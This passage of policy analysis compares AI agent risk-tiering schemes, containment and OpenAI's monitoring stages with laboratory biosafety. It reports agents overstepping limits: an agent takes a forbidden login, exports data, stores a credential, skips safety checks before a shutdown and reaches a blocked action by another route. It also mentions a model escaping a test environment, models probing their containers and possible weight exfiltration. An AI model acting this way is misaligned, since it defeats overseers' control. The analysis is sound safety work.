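The case studies rely on each company's judgment about its own agents. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) of the Responsible AI Institute tried to turn that judgment into a repeatable score in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which rates an agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions. Several describe the agent's reach, including the systems it can access, the number of people a failure would affect, the sensitivity of its data and the routes by which data can leave. Others cover matters such as autonomy, memory and control over other agents, but none of the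 twelve measures the model's ability.

An agent goes into the top tier if it scores high on any dimension, or if it works with no human involvement beyond monitoring. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging the scores could not hide a serious danger. In their example, a system that advises doctors or bankers scores low on eight dimensions and averages 1.42 out of 3, but its access to regulated data puts it in the top tier. The recommended controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the organisation's board may have to approve the deployment.

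The rule makes the tiers lopsided. An agent can be in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on all twelve dimensions, and none of the seven example agents does. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is in the middle tier, because it remembers the current session and can see confidential code. The average score hardly matters, because a single score above 1 moves an agent up a tier, and if every score is 1, the average is also 1.

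Under the rubric, the billing agent would be in the top tier on the live systems, where it can irreversibly disclose customer data. In the sealed container, it would probably be in the middle tier, because the code is confidential. That difference is sensible, but the agent would also be in the top tier on the laptop and the public website, since both connect it to outside services.

Under the rule, a company also gets little credit for partial improvements. If an agent scores high on both system access and routes for data to leave, closing those routes makes it safer but does not change its tier. Liu and colleagues defend the rule's strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This is true of unrelated properties. However, sensitive data is much less dangerous in an agent that cannot send it anywhere, and the rubric still puts that agent in the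 top tier.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on who fills in the form, and their own examples show how much. They describe transaction agents as able to make payments, yet they give their example agent the lowest score for authority to act, which the rubric defines as read-only or advisory. The highest score, for full authority to carry out transactions, would have moved the agent from the middle tier to the top.

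Singapore's government technology agency has a separate framework, also abbreviated ARC. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes it as centred on capabilities, meaning the actions an agent can take with its tools, such as running code or making payments. The framework is therefore closer to tiers based on reach than to OpenAI's thresholds.

### Microsoft's argument for restricting the environment

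The TrustX rubric measures an agent's reach but does not cover how to reduce it. In August 2026 two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, published a detailed account of how to do so, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* It draws on a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in live cloud systems.

Mehta and Agarwal describe four failures, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the agent obtained a login it was not supposed to have. In another, it sent a test image to an unvetted outside service to extract the text. In a third, it found a customer's credential and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The fourth was an unwarranted shutdown of a virtual machine. The agent was supposed to make five safety checks first, but a logging service failed after the third. The agent went ahead because the situation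 resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe.

Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, and rebuilt the product on that assumption. Code written by the agent now runs in a separate virtual machine, which blocks outgoing connections unless someone has allowed them. Real login credentials never enter that machine. When a tool needs to log in somewhere, it gets a placeholder valid for one operation at one destination, and a gateway outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for the real credential.

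The agent can read data on its own, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. It also cannot do more for users than their own permissions allow. Without this last restriction, a junior employee could use a shared agent to make changes that only an administrator should make.

Microsoft found the approval rule too crude, because restarting a spare test machine and restarting a critical one both count as changes. It is building a separate checker that considers the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and lets low-risk changes go ahead. Dayos handles tickets similarly, but it sorts types of request in advance, while Microsoft's checker would assess each action as it comes up. The Dayos method would be easier to write into rules that fix tiers beforehand.

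### Why reach is an attractive basis for a tier

A hard limit on what an agent can reach restricts the damage whether the cause is an attacker redirecting the agent, a misaligned model, a careless instruction from an employee, or the agent's own mistake. A safeguard against prompt injection helps with the first cause and does little about the others. An agent with no access to the customer database cannot delete customer records in any of these cases.

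Where an agent runs and what it can reach matter more as models improve. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. Microsoft also argues that better models will make fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can still do as much harm.

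A limit can even make the size of the worst case known in advance. One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources authorises a maximum total bank transfer, equal to the expected salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so it cannot disclose them. If the hardware works as intended, Terminal 3 knows the most that one run could pay out without having to predict how the model might fail.

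Limits on reach are also easier to inspect than a model's abilities. Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge remained ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial. By contrast, an auditor can read an agent's list of permissions, try a forbidden action and see whether it fails. IMDA recommends this kind of test before deployment.

It also describes a test carried out in practice. Knovel, a consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments would reveal information to employees who were not authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business, asked indirect questions about areas that an account could not access, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. This takes some work, but a company can do it without knowing how the model was trained.

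Outsiders can sometimes check the limits too. Anthropic published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, so anyone can examine it. But inspection can miss ways around a limit. Microsoft found that its agent could still carry out a blocked action by another route. Whether isolation holds against more capable models is a separate question.

Setting tiers this way also spares harmless uses from heavy requirements. An agent that only summarises meeting notes can stay in a low tier even if its model is powerful, and the company can focus on the agents that could do real damage. Dayos can leave 60% of its tickets to the agent and save its engineers for the rest. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, lets users relax the approval rules for a prototype with no live credentials and tighten them for a project connected to live systems.

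Setting tiers by where an agent runs and what it can reach also gives companies a reason to build good containers, but only if ordinary agents can qualify for the lowest tier. The TrustX rubric makes it nearly impossible for them to do so.

### Usefulness comes from access

The obvious objection is that agents are useful because of their access. An agent in a sealed container can suggest a fix for the billing program, but it can't repair the live system when customers are being charged twice. Anthropic concedes that the container behind claude.ai limits what the agent can do as well as the damage it can cause.

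Companies will therefore keep widening access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It says such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. If this is typical, either the most valuable agents will all end up in the top tier, or companies will find reasons to describe their environments as safer than they are.

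Microsoft replies that a company can restrict the environment and still give the agent a lot of freedom inside it. Its agent can install software and run any program in its own virtual machine, because the important limits are outside that machine. Claude Code is evidence for this. Its sandbox took away network access by default, but it also removed most of the permission requests, so the agent could work for longer without interrupting developers. They found the firm boundary less of a nuisance than the constant requests.

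A company can also expand access gradually. In October 2025 GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, gave coding agents to its own staff only. It kept the agents away from critical systems and did not let them connect to outside tools. According to IMDA, GovTech used this period to set up central monitoring and test its safeguards, and was beginning to extend the agents to other agencies when version 1.5 of the framework came out. Under a tiered scheme, each expansion would bring stricter requirements, and the company could have the added access if it met them.

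This reply is persuasive for agents that need freedom to experiment but only a narrow way to affect the outside world. It is weaker when the agent's job requires the dangerous action. A repair agent must be able to restart live machines, and no boundary can allow every necessary restart while preventing every harmful one. For those restarts, Microsoft still relies on human approval, which has the attention problems that Anthropic found.

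Convenience also works against the principle. Microsoft's setup instructions for the same agent recommend a private network for live business systems and unrestricted network access only for short-term tests without sensitive data. But unrestricted access is the default, so customers get the test setting unless they change it.

Anthropic does not rely on the environment alone either. In April 2026 it decided that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage for a general release, and it describes model capability as an important part of a deployment's total risk. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems. Until then, the model's ability determines whether customers get it at all, and the isolation of each product matters only for the models that are released. Two-step schemes for capability and permission make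 roughly this order explicit.

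## The case for combining capability and environment

Capability tiers don't account for the credentials an agent holds, and Singapore's list of risk factors omits the model's capability. A rule can combine capability and environment in three ways. Under a two-step rule, capability determines the most an agent may be allowed, and the circumstances of the deployment then determine how much of that it gets. A grid sets requirements for each combination of capability level and environment type. A weighted score converts every factor into points and adds them up.

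### Putting numbers on isolation

A simple model shows why the two variables belong together. Suppose an agent's task goes badly wrong with probability f. If that happens, the isolation around the agent holds with probability h, and the company loses L_in, the cost of cleaning up inside the container. If the isolation does not hold, the company loses L_out, which is usually much larger. The expected loss per task, meaning the average over a very large number of tasks, is:

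f × [h × L_in + (1 − h) × L_out]

The figures below are for a hypothetical agent that fails at one task in a thousand (f = 0.001), where a contained failure costs $1,000 and an uncontained one costs $10 million.

| Isolation | h | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10,000 |
| Holds in 90% of failures | 0.9 | About $1,001 |
| Holds in 99.9% of failures | 0.999 | About $11 |

In the last row, the bracketed sum is $999 plus $10,000, and a thousandth of that is about $11. Roughly $10 of that comes from the one failure in a thousand that gets out. The two containers differ in expected loss by a factor of about 91, although a company might call both sandboxes.

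Suppose an uncontained failure costs only $10,000, because the agent runs on a weak model or has no valuable credentials. The expected loss per task is then $10 with no isolation, about $1.90 with the weaker container and about $1.01 with the stronger one. Upgrading the container saves less than a dollar per task, compared with $990 in the previous example. A rule-maker therefore needs to know what an agent could do outside its container to decide how much isolation it needs.

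### Why isolation may get weaker as models improve

h depends on the model as well as the container, so a company can't measure it once and reuse the figure for every model. Like other software, containers have flaws, and a model that is good at finding unknown flaws may find the ones in its own container. The same container can therefore have a high h with one model and a lower h with its successor. OpenAI had reason to take this seriously after the July 2026 incident in which one of its models got out of a test environment.

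The kind of failure also affects h, the chance that isolation holds once something has gone wrong. If an agent deletes the wrong file by mistake, an ordinary container will probably stop the damage from spreading. An agent that an attacker has redirected, or one whose model is misaligned, may deliberately test the container for a way out. Better models make fewer careless mistakes, so deliberate attempts could make up a larger share of failures.

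An improved model can therefore raise the expected loss even if it fails less often. If a new model in the example halves the failure rate to 0.0005 but reduces h from 0.999 to 0.99, the expected loss rises from about $11 to about $50 per task. A company that looked only at the failure rate would conclude that the risk had fallen.

### What the average hides

Expected loss is a reasonable guide to harms that a company can absorb and learn from, but a poor guide to catastrophes. If an uncontained failure cost $100 billion instead of $10 million, but the isolation failed only once in ten million failures, the expected loss would still be about $11 per task. A large company could survive the $10 million accident, but the $100 billion one could ruin it and many people who never agreed to the risk. Most of that loss would fall on outsiders, so a company counting only its own costs would also underestimate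 L_out.

Nobody could verify the one-in-ten-million figure either. If isolation has held in all n failures, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the rate at which it breaks at no more than about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. Showing that a container breaks no more than once in a thousand failures therefore takes about 3,000 failures without an escape, and showing that it breaks no more than once in ten million takes about 30 million. The count must also restart when a more capable model goes into the container.

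These problems are a reason to keep some requirements in place however well isolated a model appears to be. OpenAI's 2025 framework does this for Critical models.

### ExxonMobil's two-step rule

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step rule designed to fit the oil company ExxonMobil's existing reviews of AI projects. The paper compares an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still has to ask for approval.

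Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5, without considering what anyone plans to let it do. Each rating has a matching limit on autonomy, from A1 to A5.

| Capability | What the system can do | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when someone calls it, such as recognising a pattern | A1: people do the task and call the system for single steps |
| C2 | Reason about a question and give advice | A2: the system recommends, and people act |
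| C3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | A3: the system acts under supervision |
| C4 | Work out its own steps towards a goal | A4: people set the goal and limits but do not approve each step |
| C5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | A5: people set policies, and the system makes the decisions |

The reviewers then use the company's normal risk assessment to decide whether the risk would be acceptable. They consider how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level of autonomy. If it is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

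One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents is rated C3, but together they can take a request to "find and fix" gaps, diagnose the cause and start a repair job, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. They still hold it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream.

Another system advises engineers at oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. It is rated C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only to give advice (A2). Engineers can reject a bad recommendation, but they cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

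Separating the two ratings makes the rule easy to adjust. ExxonMobil could move the data system down to A2 if conditions got worse, or back up to A3 later, without reassessing its capability. Zheng and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of the scheme to future work, so these cases show how reviewers reached their decisions but not whether those decisions prevented accidents.

"Capability" also means something different here than in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI adds requirements as a model becomes more capable, because the model could do more harm. ExxonMobil raises the ceiling on autonomy, because a more competent system can handle more of the work. A model that was expert at finding software flaws might just get a high rating as an operator. The risk assessment might identify the danger, but only if someone thought to ask about it. To deal with dangerous abilities, a two-step rule would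 have to start with a minimum set of safeguards that the environment could add to but not reduce.

### MAIAM and the highest of four ratings

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sets such a minimum. It sorts AI systems into three tiers according to who should have access to them. The bottom tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone can download. The middle tier is for research and development, with more checks on users as capability rises. The top tier is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with full records and no public weights.

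An assessor rates each system on four axes: its capability, its autonomy, how serious the consequences are in the field where it works, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating on any axis decides the tier, so a company can't move a frontier model into the bottom tier by calling it an educational product. Working for long periods with authority over outside actions also pushes a system towards the top tier, even when its capability alone would put it in the middle.

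The TrustX rubric also lets one high score decide the tier, but it doesn't rate the model's ability. MAIAM does, which closes an important gap in schemes based only on reach.

MAIAM gives no credit for isolation. A frontier model would be in the top tier whether it ran in a sealed container or on a company's live billing system. Strong evidence of safety can loosen the conditions of access within a tier, but it does not lower the tier. Because MAIAM takes the highest rating, it also cannot distinguish a system with one serious danger from one with several that make each other worse. In the expected-loss model, a capable AI system with a long reach is much more dangerous than a capable one that can't reach anything.

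### The trouble with adding up points

A weighted score can register these differences, but it brings other problems. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this formula for AI agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's freedom from human oversight, from 1 to 5. T is a score for its tools, which range from 0.5 points for reading internal data to 5 points for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. The highest possible R is 38. An agent leaves the lowest tier at 15.2 and reaches the highest at 28.5.

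Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score, T, at 20 so that a long list of harmless tools cannot give an agent a high risk score. One of their 17 invented example agents indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. If the formula added tool points to I × A without the cap or weights, this agent would score 32, including 30 points from its tools. With both, it scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier.

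The cap also limits the contribution of tools to 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. Since leaving the lowest tier takes 15.2, tool access alone cannot lift an agent out of it. Narayanan and Nagaraj consider the cap a protection against inflated scores, but it applies to dangerous tools as well as harmless ones. Four tools for irreversible actions reach the cap, as do 40 read-only ones, so giving an agent a fifth way to move money does not raise its score.

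An agent whose every action needs human approval has an A of 1. Even with the maximum harm and tool scores, it gets only 6 + 8 = 14 points, so it is always in the lowest tier. Before it runs, it needs only a check on the spread of its outputs. This puts a lot of trust in human approval, given that Claude Code's users stopped paying close attention to approval requests.

The tool term can still decide the tier of an agent whose other scores fall near a cutoff, though not that of an agent whose other scores are low. Without the tool term, seven of the 17 examples would drop a tier. For instance, an agent that reports on a bank's capital scores 24 from harm and autonomy and 5 from tools, and the total of 29 puts it just past the top tier's cutoff of 28.5.

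The formula has no term for the model's ability. Adding a capped term would help little, because even an extremely dangerous model would gain only a few points. Adding points is a poor way to represent dangers that often multiply. Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply harm by autonomy, and a better score would similarly multiply capability by reach.

### How OpenAI's safeguards vary by model and activity

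Since August 2026, OpenAI has, by its own account, adapted its safeguards to a model's capabilities, its operating environment and the level of risk. It requires its strictest security for all work related to cybersecurity and for any work involving Astra or models built for cybersecurity. A weaker model therefore gets the same security when it is used for cybersecurity work.

OpenAI's August monitoring rules depend on both the model and whether it can use tools. The lower cutoff is Sol, a less capable model than Astra.

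| Model | Reinforcement learning and tests, with tools | All other use with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable than Sol | Not covered | Not covered |
| At least as capable as Sol | Monitored | Not covered |
| Astra | Monitored | Monitored |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. A likely breach of an important security boundary alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

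OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between types of work. The total increase in computing depends on how much work the rules cover. If a company monitored a quarter of its work, measured by computing power, a 20% overhead would add 5% to its total, compared with 20% if it monitored everything. A grid of capability and environment can save money by exempting low-danger cells from monitoring.

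The delays were probably a bigger setback. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

### From research to release

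In November, OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes each stage. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also stop a research run, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds.

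Research is the most restricted stage, even though it has no customers, because the models have not finished their safety training and carry out huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. Research projects can also be very large. In one of OpenAI's examples, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

The earlier illustrative figures show why scale matters. If 10,000 agents each did one task, with a failure rate of 0.001 and h at 0.999, the chance of at least one uncontained failure would be about 1%. With h at 0.9, it would be about 63%. These percentages assume that the failures are independent, which may not be true for copies of the same model, since they could all exploit the same flaw in the container.

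Internal deployment begins when staff start using the model for ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk and first tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. After that, it relies more on the model's behaviour, automated filters and close monitoring than on isolation. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protection against malicious users, investigates suspicious accounts and has outsiders test its most capable models.

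METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued for attention to the stages before release. An agent inside a company might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside hardware, and a test just before public release would come too late to prevent either. In September 2026, OpenAI went further than proposing a review between stages and wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

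The stages take into account how much evidence the company has about a model's behaviour, which a simple grid of capability and environment leaves out. A model need not become any less capable to move from a sealed research system to the company's live systems, but the company must have more evidence about how it behaves. OpenAI treats that evidence as partly compensating for weaker isolation, which is sensible only if the tests are informative.

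### Are combined schemes too complicated?

A rule with more inputs is easier to misapply. If each of the six properties of environment control had only three grades, there would be 729 possible environments, even before considering the model. Zheng and colleagues warn that reviewers may apply an overly complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it, so they limit both of their scales to five levels. Because capability also limits autonomy, only 15 of the 25 possible pairs can occur, and reviewers deal with one question at a time.

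Grids are harder to keep simple. Even OpenAI's 2025 framework, with two thresholds and three types of ability, left room for doubt about which safeguards apply. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists the safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, but says only that large internal deployments "probably" need protection against misalignment.

Gaps between the cells can also be dangerous. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run that used tools. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, it was monitoring all internal use that involved tools. This requires more monitoring than a detailed grid would, but staff no longer have to decide which internal uses of tools are risky enough to monitor.

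### Are they easy to game?

Companies can also manipulate the inputs, and a weighted score is especially vulnerable because small changes can add up to a lower tier. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's example, the capital-reporting agent has a harm rating of 10, the maximum. If the business unit rated it 9 instead, its total would fall from 29 to 26.6, and the agent would leave the top tier. The unit would then avoid that tier's requirements, including tests against prompt injection and at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning. The chief risk officer or a delegate has to countersign the rating, but choosing between a 9 and a 10 is a matter of opinion.

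Cheating is harder when a system's highest rating decides its tier. Understating a model's autonomy achieves nothing if its capability already puts it in the top tier. Toh and Jain also allow an assessor to place a system provisionally in the next tier up until the developer supplies evidence of safety, so the developer gains nothing by withholding evidence. The drawback is that a company gets no credit for improving containment.

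Under a two-step rule, the incentives depend on what the capability rating is for. A team at ExxonMobil that wants more autonomy for its agent has a reason to overstate what the agent can do, while a developer that wants to avoid OpenAI-style safeguards has a reason to understate it. If one rating served both purposes, misstating it in either direction would put the company at some disadvantage, although a single rating could not fully capture both competence at a job and the ability to cause a disaster. Descriptions of the environment have no similar check, because whenever isolation lowers the requirements, a company gains by making its environment sound more controlled than it is.

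## How laboratory biosafety matches containment to the organism

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the first edition of its laboratory biosafety manual in 1983, and Anthropic later named its AI Safety Levels after laboratory biosafety levels. A company gains by exaggerating how controlled its environment is only if control lowers its requirements, and in biosafety it usually doesn't.

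### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists use two scales that are easy to confuse because both are numbered from 1 to 4. Risk groups classify organisms by the risk they pose to a healthy adult, with group 4 the most dangerous, according to Virginia Tech's guide *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels*. Biosafety levels describe laboratories, including the building, the equipment and the way people work there. A group 3 virus stays in group 3 wherever it is kept, even in a place that doesn't meet any biosafety level.

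Even an organism's risk group depends a little on local conditions. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) note in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* that countries assign risk groups themselves and often consider local factors, such as whether a disease already circulates there. A disease new to an area is more dangerous because fewer people there are immune.

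The table below gives an organism that laboratories typically handle at each level. The controls come from the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), which covers work with genetically modified micro-organisms and has four similar containment levels. Each level adds controls to those of the level before.

| Level | Typical organism | Main physical controls |
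|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | An easily cleaned bench, protective clothing, and a steam steriliser on the site |
| 2 | *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a cause of food poisoning | Restricted access, a warning sign, steps to minimise airborne droplets, and treatment of waste to kill the organism |
| 3 | The SARS coronavirus | Separation from other rooms, air pressure low enough that air leaks inwards, filters on outgoing air, and a ventilated safety cabinet |
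| 4 | Ebola virus | An airlock, filters on incoming air too, showers, a full change of clothes on the way in and out, and treatment of water from sinks and showers |

Controls at the first two levels mostly protect the people doing the work. From level 3 up, the room itself serves as a barrier that protects everyone else.

These pairings of organisms and biosafety levels are only typical. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a risk assessment determines the biosafety level, and laboratories may handle the same organism at different levels depending on the work, volume and concentration.

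### Why WHO dropped the fixed link

Many laboratories had come to assume that an organism's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. WHO says in the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) that earlier editions had led to this "misconception". The risk also depends on what people do with the organism and how well they do it.

The new edition abandons both scales (Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published*, 2021). A laboratory now first estimates the initial risk, which is the risk of the work without control measures. It then chooses measures, estimates the residual risk, and decides whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the laboratory adds measures or does not do the work.

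Laboratory biosafety measures come in three sets. Core requirements, such as good technique and trained staff, apply to all work with biological agents. Heightened control measures, such as a safety cabinet for work that produces airborne droplets, address particular dangers. Maximum containment is for the rare work that could end in catastrophe, such as experiments on a disease that has been eradicated worldwide.

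WHO illustrates the method with an unnamed organism that spreads through the air, can infect people in small doses and responds to treatment. The description would fit the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

| Work | Initial risk | Measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a sputum sample in which the organism is dead | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Examining a sputum smear under a microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
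| Growing the organism on a solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium | Core requirements and, for example, respiratory protection | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to identify strains | High | Core requirements and, for example, a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres for an animal study | High | Core requirements and, for example, a safety cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |

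The organism is the same in every row. Growing it creates many more infectious particles, and a large culture can release more of them than a smear on a slide. If the organism were in risk group 3, a laboratory that matched containment levels to risk groups would do all five jobs in a level 3 room.

That would be expensive, and WHO wanted rules that poorer countries could afford. Most clinical and diagnostic work needs only the core requirements, so a hospital may be able to test for a dangerous disease without a specialised building. However, WHO does not let a laboratory declare a risk acceptable just because it lacks the money to reduce it, so the laboratory must find the resources or not do the work.

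Expensive buildings also do little to prevent accidents caused by human factors, such as a worker not knowing how to use a safety cabinet. WHO cites a review which found that human factors caused most recent laboratory infections, and that equipment failures were a less common cause.

The new approach has a drawback in that it relies on each laboratory's judgment. Blacksell and colleagues, several of whom, including Blacksell, contributed to the WHO manual, acknowledge that laboratories find the approach hard to apply, partly because they are unfamiliar with the methods and disagree about how much risk to tolerate. A fixed level is cruder, but two inspectors are more likely to agree on whether a laboratory meets it. The four levels remain in use in the United States and in EU law.

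### The EU's two regimes for modified organisms

The EU has separate laws for genetically modified organisms inside and outside containment. "Contained use" means work in which specific measures limit the organism's contact with people and the environment. "Deliberate release" means intentionally introducing an organism into the environment without such measures, for example by planting a modified crop in an open field. According to EPA Ireland's *Contained use of GMOs*, the contained-use directive covers only micro-organisms, but Ireland also applies its own version to modified plants and animals.

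Under the contained-use rules, a laboratory first identifies the organism's harmful properties and gives it a provisional risk level. It can then raise or lower this level to reflect the scale and type of work and the environment that an escape would expose. For example, a microbe that attacks only one kind of plant is less of a concern where that plant doesn't grow. This assessment places the work in one of four classes, each with its own containment level. If the class is in doubt, the laboratory must apply the stricter measures unless it has enough evidence to persuade the authority otherwise.

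The class also determines how much permission the laboratory needs. Once it has notified the authority about its premises, it can start new class 1 work without notifying it again. Work in classes 3 and 4 needs prior consent. The authority must decide within 45 days if the premises already have consent for work of the same or a higher class, and within 90 days otherwise. The required containment is the same in both cases.

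The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires anyone planning a deliberate release to submit a risk assessment, a description of the site, and plans for monitoring and emergencies. They can go ahead only with the authority's written consent. According to the preamble, this caution is needed because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible.

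The preamble also sets out a "step by step" principle. Developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if the results of earlier ones indicate that it is safe. A modified crop might move from a greenhouse to a small plot, then to larger fields, and then to the market. The developer has to report the results of each release to the authority, and no product should go on sale without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect. Consent to sell a product lasts at most ten years and comes with a monitoring plan.

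Once regulators have enough experience of a type of organism in a particular ecosystem, they can also agree to ask for less information about similar releases. The European Commission has since proposed a Biotech Act that would amend the directive and add provisions for modified micro-organisms, according to Applied Microbiology International's *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*.

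OpenAI follows a similar pattern, with safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main difference is that OpenAI reviews its own models, whereas a company that wants to plant a modified crop needs consent from a public authority.

### Containment as a requirement and as a discount

Biosafety rules mostly treat containment as a requirement determined by the hazard, and rarely as a reason to waive other precautions.

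Under WHO's definition, a laboratory estimates initial risk as if it had no controls, so buying a better safety cabinet cannot move its work into a lower category. The cabinet reduces the residual risk, which determines whether the work may go ahead.

If laboratories instead chose their precautions based on residual risk, they could end up removing the controls that had reduced it. In WHO's example, growing a small culture is high-risk work that calls for a safety cabinet, which reduces the risk to low or medium. The laboratory could then reclassify the work as medium-risk, for which the example measure is respiratory protection, and remove the cabinet, which would raise the risk back to high. A lower risk rating is safe only while the control that justifies it stays in place, so someone has to keep checking that it does.

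A laboratory can still reduce its requirements by changing the work. WHO suggests using a killed or weakened organism, a smaller volume, or a less hazardous procedure. These changes are a better reason to relax the requirements because they reduce the danger before any containment is added.

EU law relaxes one requirement for contained work. A laboratory doesn't need written consent to work with a class 1 microbe, but it would need consent to spray the same microbe on a field. It has to maintain the containment to stay under the lighter rules, and a more dangerous microbe would require both stronger containment and more permission.

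The biosafety approach, applied to the billing agent, would work much like the strict rule in OpenAI's framework, which requires testing the model even if it runs in a container. Under WHO's revised approach, precautions should also depend on the task. An agent that only sorts fault reports may need fewer precautions than one that writes and runs code, even if both use the same model.

### How containment has failed

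In spring 2004, SARS spread from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, nearly a year after the original epidemic had ended. Fleck's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* reports that the Beijing outbreak was the third of four linked to laboratories since July 2003.

According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, investigators think staff at the institute treated the virus in a level 3 laboratory to kill it, then used it in experiments in an ordinary laboratory. By their account, nobody had evaluated how well the treatment worked or checked each batch to make sure the virus was dead. The first two workers diagnosed with SARS that spring had not entered the level 3 laboratory that year.

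One of them, a graduate student, infected her mother and a nurse, and the nurse infected five more people. Doctors did not diagnose the student with SARS until about four weeks after she fell ill. The outbreak had nine confirmed cases, and investigators later found antibodies in two other laboratory workers who had been ill in February. Parry (2004), in *Breaches of safety regulations are probable cause of recent SARS outbreak*, reports one death. The authorities quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui province, and the outbreak ended within a month.

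A WHO statement in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons for Global Public* (2004) calls the untested virus the most likely cause, although it does not fully exclude others. If that is right, the outbreak happened because the virus left strict containment when staff believed it was harmless and nobody had checked. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* strongly recommended biosafety level 3 for work with the live virus, and the later statement recommended at least level 2 for killed virus.

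A laboratory's physical barriers, which include its drains, can also fail. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in southern England. According to Blacksell and colleagues, contaminated wastewater leaked from old, damaged drainage pipes and reached nearby farms.

Blacksell and colleagues searched for published reports of such failures worldwide between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of organisms. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections and ten of the escapes. One escape, at Pirbright, had an engineering cause, and the reports gave no cause for the other five.

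The counts are a poor measure of how much harm an escape can do. The worst escape began in 2019 at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, which had reportedly used expired disinfectant. Investigators linked it to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the total of 309 does not include them.

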